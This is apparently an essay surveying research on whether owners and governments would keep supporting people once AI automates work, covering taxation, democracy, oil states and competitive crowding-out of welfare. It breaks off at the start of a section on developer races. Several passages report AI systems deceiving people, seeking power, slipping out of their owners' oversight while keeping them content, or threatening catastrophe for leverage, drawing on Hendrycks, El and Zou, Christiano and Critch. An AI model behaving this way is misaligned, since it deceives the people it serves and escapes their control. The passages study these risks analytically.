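*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that owners of capital have had a strong interest in public education and healthcare because they have always depended on workers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, gives the example of Silicon Valley companies that cook for their programmers and do their laundry because good programmers are hard to find. If AI wrote all the code, employers would not have to compete for programmers.

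Governments need workers too, because they tax them. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue. A government that depends on taxing wages gains when its citizens are healthy and well educated. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes, the government would gain more from building power stations for them than from spending on health and education. Drago and Laine point out that parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the state would no longer have an economic reason to fund schools.

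Governments already spend heavily on people who will never pay the money back, such as pensioners. But pensions are weak evidence of how a state would treat people who had never worked and had no political power, because pensioners vote and most of them paid taxes for decades.

### Who would buy the output

Owners might have to support people in order to have customers. The economist Alex Imas examines this idea in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, using the example of an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

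Imas then puts numbers on a larger economy. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. There is also some basic spending, initially 38, that doesn't depend on income. If workers get 60% of income, people spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of each extra dollar. Output settles where it equals total spending:

Y = 38 + 0.62Y, so Y = 100

If AI then cuts labour's share to 5%, people spend only 23.5% of each extra dollar. Cheaper goods raise basic spending to 40, but output still falls by almost half, to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though the economy's machines could produce more than ever.

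Imas thinks such a collapse is unlikely. In this example, basic spending would only have to double to prevent it, and rich people have always found new things to want, such as air conditioning, foreign travel and cosmetic surgery. Owners can also invest what they don't spend. When Imas adds investment to the model, owners would have to invest more than half of output to keep the economy from shrinking. He calls this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments than now. But full automation could provide them, because robots could build more robots and each would be as useful as the last.

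Much of the economy could run without ordinary consumers, because owners could do business with one another. One might sell robots to a second, who uses them to build rockets for a third. Drago and Laine suggest that some owners would want to colonise Mars and that most would spend heavily on their own security.

Owners as a group also wouldn't profit from giving people money to spend. Suppose they pay $100 in tax, and the recipients spend it all on the owners' products, which cost $20 to make. The owners get their $100 back, but they have used $20 worth of resources they could have used for themselves. They break even only if those resources would otherwise have stood idle, as on Imas's island. A single owner could still profit if other owners paid most of the tax.

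### A ladder of goods

Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models this conflict between owners. Everyone in the model buys goods in the same order, starting with necessities, and takes one unit of each until their money runs out. Richer people therefore buy everything that poorer people buy, plus goods that come later in the order.

Anyone can make each good by an old method that takes cO units of unskilled ("raw") labour per item. A single owner, whom Saint-Paul calls an oligarch, controls a modern method that takes only cN units per item but also requires a fixed number of skilled staff. The owner charges cO, because customers would switch to the old method at any higher price, and makes cO − cN on each item. This margin covers the skilled staff's salaries only if enough people buy the good. Mass production of luxuries therefore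 depends on a middle class, which in this model consists of the skilled staff.

AI then replaces the skilled staff. Every owner saves on salaries, but owners whose goods only the middle class could afford lose their customers. Everyone who isn't an owner now earns the same income, l, from raw labour.

Suppose the government taxes profits at a rate t and pays the proceeds to everyone equally as a basic income, z. Mass production then extends up the ladder as far as a point j*:

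z = t(cO − cN)l / [cO(1 − t) + t·cN]

j* = l / [cO(1 − t) + t·cN]

Suppose raw labour earns 1, the old cost is 1 and the new cost is 0.2. Without a tax, people can afford everything up to 1 on the ladder. With a 50% tax, both denominators are 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the basic income is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and people can afford everything up to 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If each whole step on the ladder contains 100 kinds of goods, they can now buy about 167 kinds instead of 100.

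The basic income is so large because part of it comes back as tax. Profits are 0.8 before the tax, so the government first collects 0.4. People spend this on goods they couldn't afford before, owners make 0.32 in profit on the sales, and the government collects another 0.16. The next round brings in 0.064, and all the rounds add up to 0.67.

The tax affects owners very differently depending on what they make:

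| Profit after tax | No tax | 41.7% tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a necessity (0.5 on the ladder) | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Maker of a luxury (1.5 on the ladder) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| All owners together | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

People buy the necessity whether or not they have a basic income, so its maker wants no tax. The maker of the luxury wants a tax of 41.7%, which is just enough for people to afford the luxury. With a 50% tax, owners as a group pay 0.67 but end up only 0.13 poorer, because most of the money comes back to them through sales. The 0.13 is the cost of making the extra goods.

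If one luxury maker could set policy alone, people would get a basic income just large enough to buy that maker's product. But a government may be unable to collect that much tax. If it could collect at most 30%, people could afford goods only up to 1.32 on the ladder, and the maker of a good at 1.5 would sell nothing. A maker who used to sell that good to the middle class would then prefer to keep AI out and preserve the skilled jobs. Saint-Paul calls this policy "post-Fordism", after Henry Ford, who paid his workers high wages.

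The result changes if owners compete by paying politicians. Each side will offer up to what it stands to gain or lose, so the policy with the highest total profits wins. A 50% tax would cost the makers of necessities a combined 0.40, while the makers of luxuries would gain only 0.27, so the makers of necessities outbid them and the basic income is zero.

Saint-Paul finds two situations in which lobbying would block AI instead. If public pressure made heavy redistribution unavoidable once AI arrived, the makers of necessities would pay to keep AI out. And if owners valued being in business for its own sake, the ones whose firms would disappear might pay enough to stop it.

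The model doesn't cover full automation, because AI replaces only skilled staff and everyone still earns something from raw labour. Both formulas are proportional to l, so if that income fell to zero, no tax rate would produce a basic income. In the model, each owner also has only one product. Someone who owned shares in every company would care about total profits, which are highest with no tax. If rich investors spread their money widely, as Trammell expects, even the shareholders of luxury firms would lose their reason to support a basic income.

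### What oil states show

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Economists call them rentier states, and many have served ordinary people badly despite their oil or minerals. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same bad incentives, which they call the intelligence curse.

One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo. It has over $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence, because unmined minerals bring in no income and the country has been through terrible wars.

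A much better comparison, which they take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had income from natural resources of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. So a ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes may still provide for them, but they can't count on it.

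Norway did better still, with an oil fund that held over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most states became less democratic after such discoveries, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain Norway's success.

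The Norwegian state also still needs its citizens. Oil brings in about 30% of its revenue, and Norwegians pay most of the rest, run the ministries and serve in the army. Norway's example gives good reason to think a democracy can share a windfall, but it doesn't show whether a democracy would last once the state no longer needed its citizens.

Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil in this respect. Oil eventually runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them. AI would keep improving and could replace soldiers and officials too. But there would be much more to share. With $8,000 per person, a ruler has to choose between palaces and hospitals. A hundredfold world economy would produce over $1.4 million per person, so even a very greedy ruler could pay for both.

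### Fear of revolt

Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did. Carvalho makes a similar point about nineteenth- and twentieth-century Europe, where elites gave up wealth and power partly to prevent riots and strikes.

Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a state with advanced AI. Such a state could spot nearly every plot early and defeat an armed uprising with cheap autonomous drones. A ruler who had bought peace with welfare payments could stop paying once the danger had passed. Carvalho adds that endless virtual entertainment might keep people from protesting.

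Trammell agrees that an obedient robot army would make revolutions much easier to suppress. But AI might also spread destructive power by helping more people make biological weapons. He imagines a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. This would be a crime today, but Trammell argues that laws could change. He hopes ordinary people could have enough of this power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. He compares this to people going to the gym now that few jobs keep them fit.

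Jan Kulveit argues, in a reply that Mowshowitz endorses, that such threats would stop working if machines took over the fighting too. Another problem with Trammell's virus example is that it gives the most bargaining power to whoever is most willing to kill. The rich might pay, but they might also put everyone under surveillance or try to get rid of the people who threaten them. A safer arrangement, such as giving elected bodies a veto over the use of robot soldiers, would need to be in place before the robots were deployed.

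The owners might also fight among themselves. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence* (2026), the economist Branko Milanovic suggests that some very rich people might lead the discontented against their rivals, and he cites the fall of the Roman Republic as a precedent. Rival owners would then have a reason to seek poor people's support, at least as long as poor people could still fight or vote.

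### Votes without labour power

In a democracy, poor people can vote for a share of the income from machines without threatening anyone. Trammell thinks full automation would make this politically easier. Nobody would need to keep a large share of their earnings as a reward for hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

But democracy may have depended on the economic value of ordinary people. Trammell traces this argument to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, and its application to AI to Ben Garfinkel (2021). When most wealth was farmland, elites had reason to fear that voters would divide it among the peasants. Industrialization made democracy less threatening to them, because a car factory is much harder to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Elites also had more to lose by resisting democracy, because industrialists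 gained from educated workers and lost a lot of money when those workers went on strike, and governments needed ordinary men for their armies.

Full automation would remove much of elites' reason to provide for everyone else. Strikes would be pointless, armies wouldn't need conscripts, and elites would gain nothing from educating the public. Elites would also have more to fear from elections, because most voters might live on government payments and want larger ones. Democracy has been common for only about the last 200 of the roughly 5,000 years that states have existed.

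This account has important exceptions. India, for example, became a democracy while most of its people were still farmers. Even if industry helped create democracy, democracy could outlast the conditions that produced it. Britain still supports a royal family centuries after its kings stopped leading armies, although supporting one family costs much less than supporting a whole population.

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, takes a less mechanical view of institutions. He co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (described in *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*). The paper uses Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" between anarchy and tyranny, in which a society stays free only while the government and organised citizens are both strong. On this view, owning capital is only one source of power, and AI could strengthen either side. A government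 could use it to watch everyone, but citizens could use it to check the government's accounts or take officials to court.

Krier is also wary of long-range forecasts. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says they rest on many assumptions, any one of which can change the result. People without property would end up with nothing only if machines took over all the work, democracy failed, threats stopped working, and nearly every owner refused to help. If each of these had an 80% chance, independently of the others, all four would happen about 41% of the time, which is well short of certain but would still be an enormous risk.

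Democracy might also fail without anyone abolishing it. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of her views, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar thinks elections and laws could formally continue while a small group with very capable AI worked around them. A government that depended on taxes from a few AI companies would have a strong reason to listen to them. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that AI's need for computing power has already concentrated capital and made the technology industry keener to influence its regulators.

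Workers can still win concessions. Dorrell describes how Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts by striking in 2023. American dockworkers later demanded a total ban on automating cranes, gates and lorries, but won only protection against fully automated equipment. People are much more likely to win a legal claim to part of the machines' income while a strike can still close a port.

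### Goodwill

Mowshowitz argues that once people without capital have lost all leverage, whatever they receive is charity, even if it comes through the government, and that they would die without it.

Not all owners would have to be generous. If supporting everyone took 4% of output, owners who together received 5% of all income could pay for it by giving away 80% of their income. Anthropic's founders have pledged the same fraction of their shares.

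Foreign aid is a rough test of how people treat strangers who can't vote them out, go on strike or threaten them. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income. The same share of a world economy a hundred times larger would be about $4,800 a year per person at today's prices. This is far below $60,000, but more than four times the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. But governments give some aid for strategic reasons, and several have recently cut it. If demand for land to run machines made food much more expensive, $4,800 might not be enough to live on.

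The companies that would benefit most from automation say they want to share the gains. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, OpenAI and Anthropic have started to propose a new social contract, with ideas such as shorter working weeks, public wealth funds and a modernised tax system. But these companies still need employees, customers and friendly governments, so their proposals are only weak evidence of what they would do if they no longer needed any of these.

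### What failure might look like

Milanovic describes a society with four classes:

- At the bottom are people with no work, whom he calls the surplus population. They get a small benefit for life and cheap entertainment around the clock.
- Above them are service workers whom AI can't yet replace. They earn low to moderate wages and always risk falling into the bottom class.
- The third class has high income from both work and capital. About 3% of Americans are now among the top tenth in both.
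- At the top are perhaps thousands of extraordinarily rich "techno-lords".

In Milanovic's sketch, everyone eats because the rich want to keep the people at the bottom quiet, but he doubts that such a society would be stable. He thinks that even 15–20% of the labour force without work would cause political trouble, since idle people have time to plot. The richest countries might then be less stable than poorer ones that had kept a middle class. His sketch describes partial automation, since it still includes millions of service workers. Under full automation, those workers would fall into the class at the bottom.

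The writer Martin Ford, whose work Imas cites, has warned that an economy built on mass markets must decline if machines take most of the jobs. But he was more frightened by a future in which the economy adapts by selling only to the rich. Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work*, quotes Ford's name for this future, "automated feudalism". Unlike medieval peasants, whose lords needed them to grow food, the peasants in Ford's future would be largely superfluous.

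Peter Frase goes further in *Four Futures* (2016), which sorts automated societies by whether they are equal and whether resources are plentiful. When resources are plentiful but a small class owns the machines and the designs, he expects "rentism", in which everyone else pays the owners for permission to use them. When resources are scarce and the hierarchy remains, he expects "exterminism". In that society, the rich no longer need poor people's work, can't or won't share what there is, and see the poor as a danger. They first wall themselves off and may eventually kill the people outside. The destructive power that Trammell hopes could protect ordinary people might make this worse, because it would give the rich more reason to fear them.

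Carvalho explores a similar outcome, in which elites cut ties with everyone else and retreat into isolated "palace households". Once machines could provide the same services as people with less energy, he writes, the elites might see no reason for the rest of the population to exist. People could be "left for dead, or worse". He sees the closest precedent in what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome, and says that AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

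Carvalho's scenario doesn't depend on the economy growing. He fears that people who can't compete with AI would stop learning skills, which would make them easier to replace, and that total output might fall dramatically. Supporting everyone would then be a real burden. But if the economy and its energy use both grew a hundredfold, giving everyone as much energy as people use today would take only 1% of the total, so the owners would save little energy by letting billions of people die. They would have more to gain from the third of the world's land that now grows people's food.

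## How competition can squeeze out spending on human welfare

Some owners would probably support people without property even if nothing forced them to. But money they spend on food and hospitals for others can't also buy machines. Owners who spend nothing on other people can reinvest more, so the generous owners might end up with too small a share of the economy to make much difference.

This crowding out of welfare doesn't require anyone to wish people harm. It needs only four premises:

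1. owners, firms or states differ in how much they spend on human wellbeing;
2. those that spend more grow more slowly;
3. the difference lasts, because heirs and successors behave much as their predecessors did;
4. nothing else, such as a tax on everyone, makes up for the slower growth.

If all four hold, wealth shifts by natural selection towards those who spend least on people. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied the same reasoning to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires that traits vary, that they are passed on, and that they affect how fast their carriers spread. AI systems competing for business would meet all three conditions, because companies would copy the ones that earned most and drop the others. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that deceive people or seek power whenever doing so gives them an advantage.

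### Giving up whatever doesn't pay

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gives an early version of the argument, about uploads, or ems, that can buy mental skills as they need them. He reasons that an upload that hires a specialised program to do its accounts will spend less than one that does its own arithmetic. Uploads that keep all their abilities may enjoy using them, but they produce less and gradually fall behind. The eventual result might be a very rich and inventive society with no conscious beings to enjoy it. In a milder version, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except drudgery.

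Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they still value things like humour, love and art for their own sake. Rivals might take these agents' resources until the agents died out. Alternatively, the eudaemonic agents might survive in the same numbers, perhaps quite comfortably, while owning a shrinking share of a growing total. Bostrom considers even this second outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up space and sunlight that could have supported better lives. Someone who asks only whether people will live well might find it acceptable.

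Selection can also be slow. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, although evolution favours those who have more. Bostrom expects selection to work much faster on uploads, because they can copy themselves. He argues that past progress is a poor reason to rule any of this out, but he doesn't claim that it will happen.

### A trap that nobody chose

Suppose ten identical companies each spend $10 million a year on healthcare for the towns where they operate. One of them stops and uses the money to cut its prices. The others lose customers until they do the same. All ten then have the same market share as before, and the towns have lost their healthcare. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this situation a multipolar trap.

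The companies' customers pay less, which is one reason competition usually benefits people. But in a fully automated economy, the customers might be other machine owners, and the townspeople might have no money to spend.

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, argues that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have kept such traps from causing as much harm as they could, and that technology will weaken all three. A very rich AI economy would have more spare resources than any earlier society, so these look like an exception at first. The blog Nintil replies that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and that the outcome changes if they are only 95% selfish. A little generosity would help a lot if supporting everyone took 4% of output.

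But the generosity would have to last. In *On Evolved Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that people may choose not to compete, but warns that tendencies like theirs will then make up a declining share of future behaviour. One of his examples of altruism is building a useful bridge. Rivals who paid nothing for the bridge can use it too, so the builder may fall behind.

In a 2025 experiment that tested a small part of this mechanism, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales test, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. El and Zou call this "Moloch's bargain", a phrase that Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces to Alexander's essay. The result is good evidence that training models to win people over can make them less honest. The experiment didn't measure how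 quickly generous owners would fall behind, because none of the models owned or reinvested anything.

### Companies that sell to each other

Alexander's later essay *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated fund buys its shares. Eventually it has no human customers either, and makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone.

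In principle, two companies could keep growing without ever selling anything to a person. One makes mining robots out of steel, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. If a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 30 tonnes before it wears out, the pair could triple in size with each generation of robots.

The essay also raises a good objection, which is that no investor has a reason to pay for a loop that gives nothing back. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and human investors ultimately owned them all. Slate Star Codex suggests that people might drop out of the loop by accident if a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and the final customer, and each wanted something slightly different from the next. If each layer passed on 95% of what the one before it wanted, less than 1% would get through all hundred. But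 errors don't usually accumulate this way, because a company that supplies the wrong thing loses its customer.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how owners might lose control without any such accident. In its scenario, companies buy software to help their managers and find that it can do nearly all of the managers' work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries like construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other because they can close deals faster. They give their human workers generous retirement packages and sell people excellent goods very cheaply, so it is hard to prove in court that they do any harm.

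Eventually, even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended for people to stop them. They gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch retells the story with events in a different order. In one version, loosely regulated countries attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler rejoins them. Similarly, stopping one company or making its AI safer might do little to change the outcome.

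The story has to explain why the owners put up with this, since an investor can own even the most efficient company and spend the dividends on hospitals. Critch answers that boards would let their AI managers consult them less and less because consultation takes time, while each board wished that the others would slow down. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects that a manager that keeps its owners happy while drifting away from what they want is misaligned. If he is right, the danger comes mainly from AI that doesn't do what its owners want, and competition increases the danger by rushing owners into relying on such AI.

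### An economy that stops answering to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest economic version of the argument, starting from how much today's economy depends on people. It says that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and that people can afford it mainly because they work. People sometimes steer the economy deliberately, through boycotts or strikes, but they influence it much more through ordinary shopping and work.

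Competition pushes firms to automate. A human expert needs years of training, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, and few such costs apply to AI. Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour, including $10 in tax, and a machine that does the same job costs $35. The employer will choose the machine, even though the worker would be cheaper without the tax. People who expect this have less reason to train for the job, which makes the machine even more attractive.

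Firms also hand over decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment to AI systems, because firms that insist on close human supervision react too slowly. Meanwhile, wages disappear and AI systems direct more of the spending. Companies produce what their buyers want, so production shifts toward what AI systems buy. Kulveit and colleagues think almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as vast computing projects whose purpose no human understands.

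People might remain rich throughout, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop making things for people because other customers are more profitable.

A fall in people's share of total spending wouldn't by itself stop businesses from making things for them. If output grew a hundredfold, people could spend more than they do now even if their share fell from 70% to 1%. A drug company or a farmer could make good profits selling to them. Producers would stop doing so only if their materials, land or energy came to cost more than human customers could pay for.

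Low consumption also doesn't prove that people have lost control. Owners who reinvested 90% of output would have an economy made up mostly of machines building machines, but they could still decide to stop reinvesting and spend the proceeds. The argument therefore depends on people losing the power to make that decision.

In a published comment on the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend. People could then ask their own AI advisers whether they were losing control. If the advisers warned that they were, the leaders of a few powerful countries could hear the same warning and act together, much as they have so far avoided nuclear war.

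Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, weakening the institutions that might have stopped them. Honest advice also doesn't settle who stops first. Governments have had good advice about climate change for decades and still acted slowly. A sudden threat to leaders' own lives would probably push them to act faster, but a gradual loss of influence might look more like climate change until quite late.

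### Two owners

Suppose two owners each start with $100 million and earn 30% a year, with continuous growth. One of them spends 2% of her wealth each year on other people's welfare, and the other spends nothing. Their fortunes grow at 28% and 30%. If w is the fraction she spends and t is the number of years, then

her wealth ÷ her rival's wealth = e^(−wt)

After 100 years, this is e^(−2), so she has about 13.5% as much as her rival.

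The return cancels out of the formula, so she would fall just as far behind at a return of 3%, although 2% of her wealth would then be two thirds of her income instead of a fifteenth. When spending is a constant fraction of wealth, fast growth means that it takes a smaller share of income, but doesn't slow the crowding out.

She would be more than a trillion times as rich as when she started, which is physically absurd on one planet. Growth at 30% would probably reach the limits of the Earth's sunlight within about three decades. At that point she would still have more than half as much as her rival, so a boom on Earth would end long before a handicap of this size ruined her.

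The result changes completely if she spends $2 million a year however rich she becomes. With c for the yearly cost, r for the return and W for her starting wealth, her wealth relative to her rival's eventually settles at

1 − c/(rW)

This is 1 − 2/(0.3 × 100), or 93.3%. She could set aside $6.7 million on the first day, pay the bill from its returns forever, and let the other $93.3 million grow as fast as her rival's fortune.

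A bill that starts at $2 million but rises every year lies somewhere between the two cases:

| Annual growth of the welfare bill | Her wealth after 100 years, compared with her rival's |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 28% | 13.5% |
| 30% | nothing: she runs out of money after 50 years |

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, that those who spend more grow more slowly, and this premise has to hold year after year. If a generous owner's spending on human welfare grows much more slowly than their fortune, it slows the fortune's growth less and less, and the owner survives.

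A fixed bill can still ruin someone who starts with too little. If she had only $6 million, her first year's returns wouldn't cover the $2 million annual bill, and she would be bankrupt within eight years. The early years of automation might therefore be dangerous, even if supporting people later became trivially cheap.

### Which costs keep growing

The cost of food, housing and medicine for a stable population stays about the same as the economy grows, unless the price of land and other fixed resources rises with it. The cost also rises if there are more claimants, as there might be if digital minds could copy themselves, or if people want a constant share of output, perhaps because they care about relative income.

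Keeping people in charge is a different kind of burden. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every large investment, and the delays reduce its growth from 30% to 28%. As the company grows, it has more investments to approve, so the delays keep slowing its growth. After 100 years, this company too is only 13.5% as large as a rival that didn't require human approval. Competition would therefore put much more pressure on human decision-making than on human living standards, which fits the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

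Competition between firms can also be harsher than in the two-owner example. If two firms make the same product for $100 and one spends another $2 per item on welfare, it may lose all its customers instead of just growing slightly more slowly. Its owners could avoid this by running the firm as efficiently as possible and paying for welfare out of their dividends. But that works only for things that money can buy afterwards, which excludes a decision that nobody made or a river that the factory has poisoned.

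### Saving now and spending later

An owner who cares about people can put off spending on their welfare until competition eases. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilisation that wanted to fill space with happy beings could expand almost as fast as one that only wanted to expand, and make the beings happy once it got there.

Christiano generalised the idea in 2013, arguing that anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, wants to survive and gather resources first. Selection would therefore favour patience over selfishness. Animals don't behave like this, because they can't plan that far ahead and can't choose what their offspring will care about. AI systems and organisations may be able to do both.

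Owners could spend a modest amount along the way and still keep most of their share of the economy. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their returns and a few reinvest only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, those few would still have about 69% of their original share.

But hungry people can't wait a century to eat, so a patient owner would have to pay for their food in the meantime. If that bill doesn't grow, the owner can afford it and still keep up with competitors.

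The argument also does little to show what patient people want. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests it with a standard equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share of the population rises when the group spreads faster than average. He starts with 1% patient altruists, who spread at a rate of 1.5; 98.8% people who care mainly about the present, who spread at 1; and 0.2% fanatics, who spread at 1.8. The fanatics also care about the future, but want to impose an ideology on it. The altruists rise to just over 20% of the population and then decline. By the same equation, they would fall to about 1% after 20 time steps, and nearly everyone else would be a fanatic.

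Crawford's fanatics win because he assumes that they recruit faster, and he agrees that no group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. He concludes only that we shouldn't be confident in either direction. Altruists may do better when groups compete through investment rather than recruitment. If a patient altruist and a patient fanatic both reinvest everything at the same return, their relative wealth stays the same, so the initial division of wealth would matter a great deal.

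### Copying the winners

Christiano made a broader version of this claim in 2019 and called it the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that people with capable AI could copy whatever an unfriendly AI does to gain influence. If people started with 99% of all resources, they would then keep roughly 99% of the influence. The name comes from a game theory argument. In some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

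The assumption fails if AI that does what people want is less capable than AI that doesn't. If trustworthy AI earned 28% and untrustworthy AI earned 30%, the owners of trustworthy AI would fall behind as fast as the owner who spent 2% of her wealth on welfare. People might also hand their money to an untrustworthy system because they wrongly thought it wise, or care too little about the future to compete for it.

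Owners' human limits could also put them at a disadvantage. The best strategy might be too complicated for an owner to understand, so they would have to approve it blindly or reject it and fall behind. People are also physically fragile, so an AI system that doesn't need air can threaten to ruin the atmosphere, while people can't credibly make the same threat.

Critch adds that parts of the economy devoted only to production might cooperate with each other better than people with many different aims do. This seems doubtful as long as firms compete for profit. An American manufacturer that gave its best designs to a Chinese rival because both aimed to maximize production would lose money and shrink.

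### When slow growth is safe

The generous owner who ends up with 13.5% of her rival's wealth can still support everyone she wants to, provided nobody takes her property. Bostrom doubts that markets would protect her. Powerful rivals might rob her openly or persuade governments to change the law in their favour. Even if they respected her property, they could be first to claim unowned resources, such as those in space.

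Her safety may depend on how her wealth compares with her rivals'. Suppose she can defend her property only while she has at least a tenth as much as her strongest rival. If she spends 2% of her wealth a year, she drops below that level after 115 years. If she spends 5%, it takes 46 years. If she spends a fixed $2 million a year instead, she never drops below it.

Weakness doesn't always lead to extinction, though. Bostrom points out that a general war over resources probably wouldn't divide neatly into those who value human welfare and those who don't. Each side would want allies, and if advanced minds could prove that their promises were permanent, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side in return for lasting protection. This route to security would be dangerous and use a lot of resources, and people with nothing to offer an ally couldn't take it.

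Values may also change. Bostrom worries that generous owners will have ungenerous heirs, but the reverse can happen too, and even a small flow in both directions can keep the generous side's share of wealth from falling towards zero. Suppose generous owners spend 2% of their wealth a year, and 1% of each side's wealth passes to the other side each year through inheritance or a change of heart. The generous side's share then settles at about 29% of all wealth. If only 0.1% changes sides each year, it settles at about 5%.

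Human families often change like this, so the third premise is fairly weak for people. It would be much stronger for AI systems that could copy their goals exactly. Exact copying could also preserve generosity, but only if enough of the first systems were generous.

Generous people may also leave the spending to each other. A million people might all want human welfare to survive, yet each might reason that their own contribution would make no difference, which Bostrom calls a free-rider problem. They could solve it by agreeing to set up a common fund, if they could make everyone pay.

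### One power above the rest

A rule that applied to everyone would remove the disadvantage. If both owners had to spend 2% of their wealth on welfare, both fortunes would grow at 28%. But if the rule covered only one country, the same competition could start again between countries.

Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control this kind of evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a widely shared moral code might be enough if it included a way to enforce itself. A singleton could tax activities that crowd out welfare and subsidise the lives it wanted to protect, and no outside rival could take advantage of its slower growth.

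This conclusion is too strong for basic living standards. A rich country with a fixed welfare bill would lose only a few per cent of its relative size, so it could support its citizens for a very long time without controlling the world. Bostrom's argument is stronger for policies that slow growth every year, such as requiring human approval for important decisions. A country that kept such a policy while others dropped it would become steadily less important, and might abandon the policy early because it expected this decline.

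A singleton could also be worse than the competition it is meant to control. Today, people can sometimes flee a brutal government, and foreign rivals can help bring it down. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might make oppression global and permanent, and he leaves open whether anyone should try to create one now.

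## Whether rivalry pushes developers to go faster than is good for people

An owner who spends a little more than a rival on human welfare may take a century to fall far behind, but an AI developer can lose customers, staff and investors within months if a competitor releases a better model. Each developer gains from speed while other people bear much of the harm, so they may all go faster than is good for people even if none wants to.

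Moving fast can harm people in two main ways. It can cause accidents, because developers in a hurry test less and may lose control of a system or let someone misuse it. It can also leave people without a livelihood, if machines take their jobs before they have found other work or another income. Most models of AI races cover only accidents. A bad enough accident would hurt the developer too, which gives it some reason to be careful. But a company whose software puts accountants out of work lacks that reason, because it has made what its customers wanted.

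### Two developers, two speeds

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion in profit. If they go equally fast, they split it evenly, but if one is faster, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Going fast can also cause accidents that damage the whole industry, so each developer that does it costs both companies $20 billion on average. Each fast developer also costs workers $60 billion in lost pay, which neither company has to cover.

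| $ billion | Developer A's profit | Developer B's profit | Workers' lost pay |
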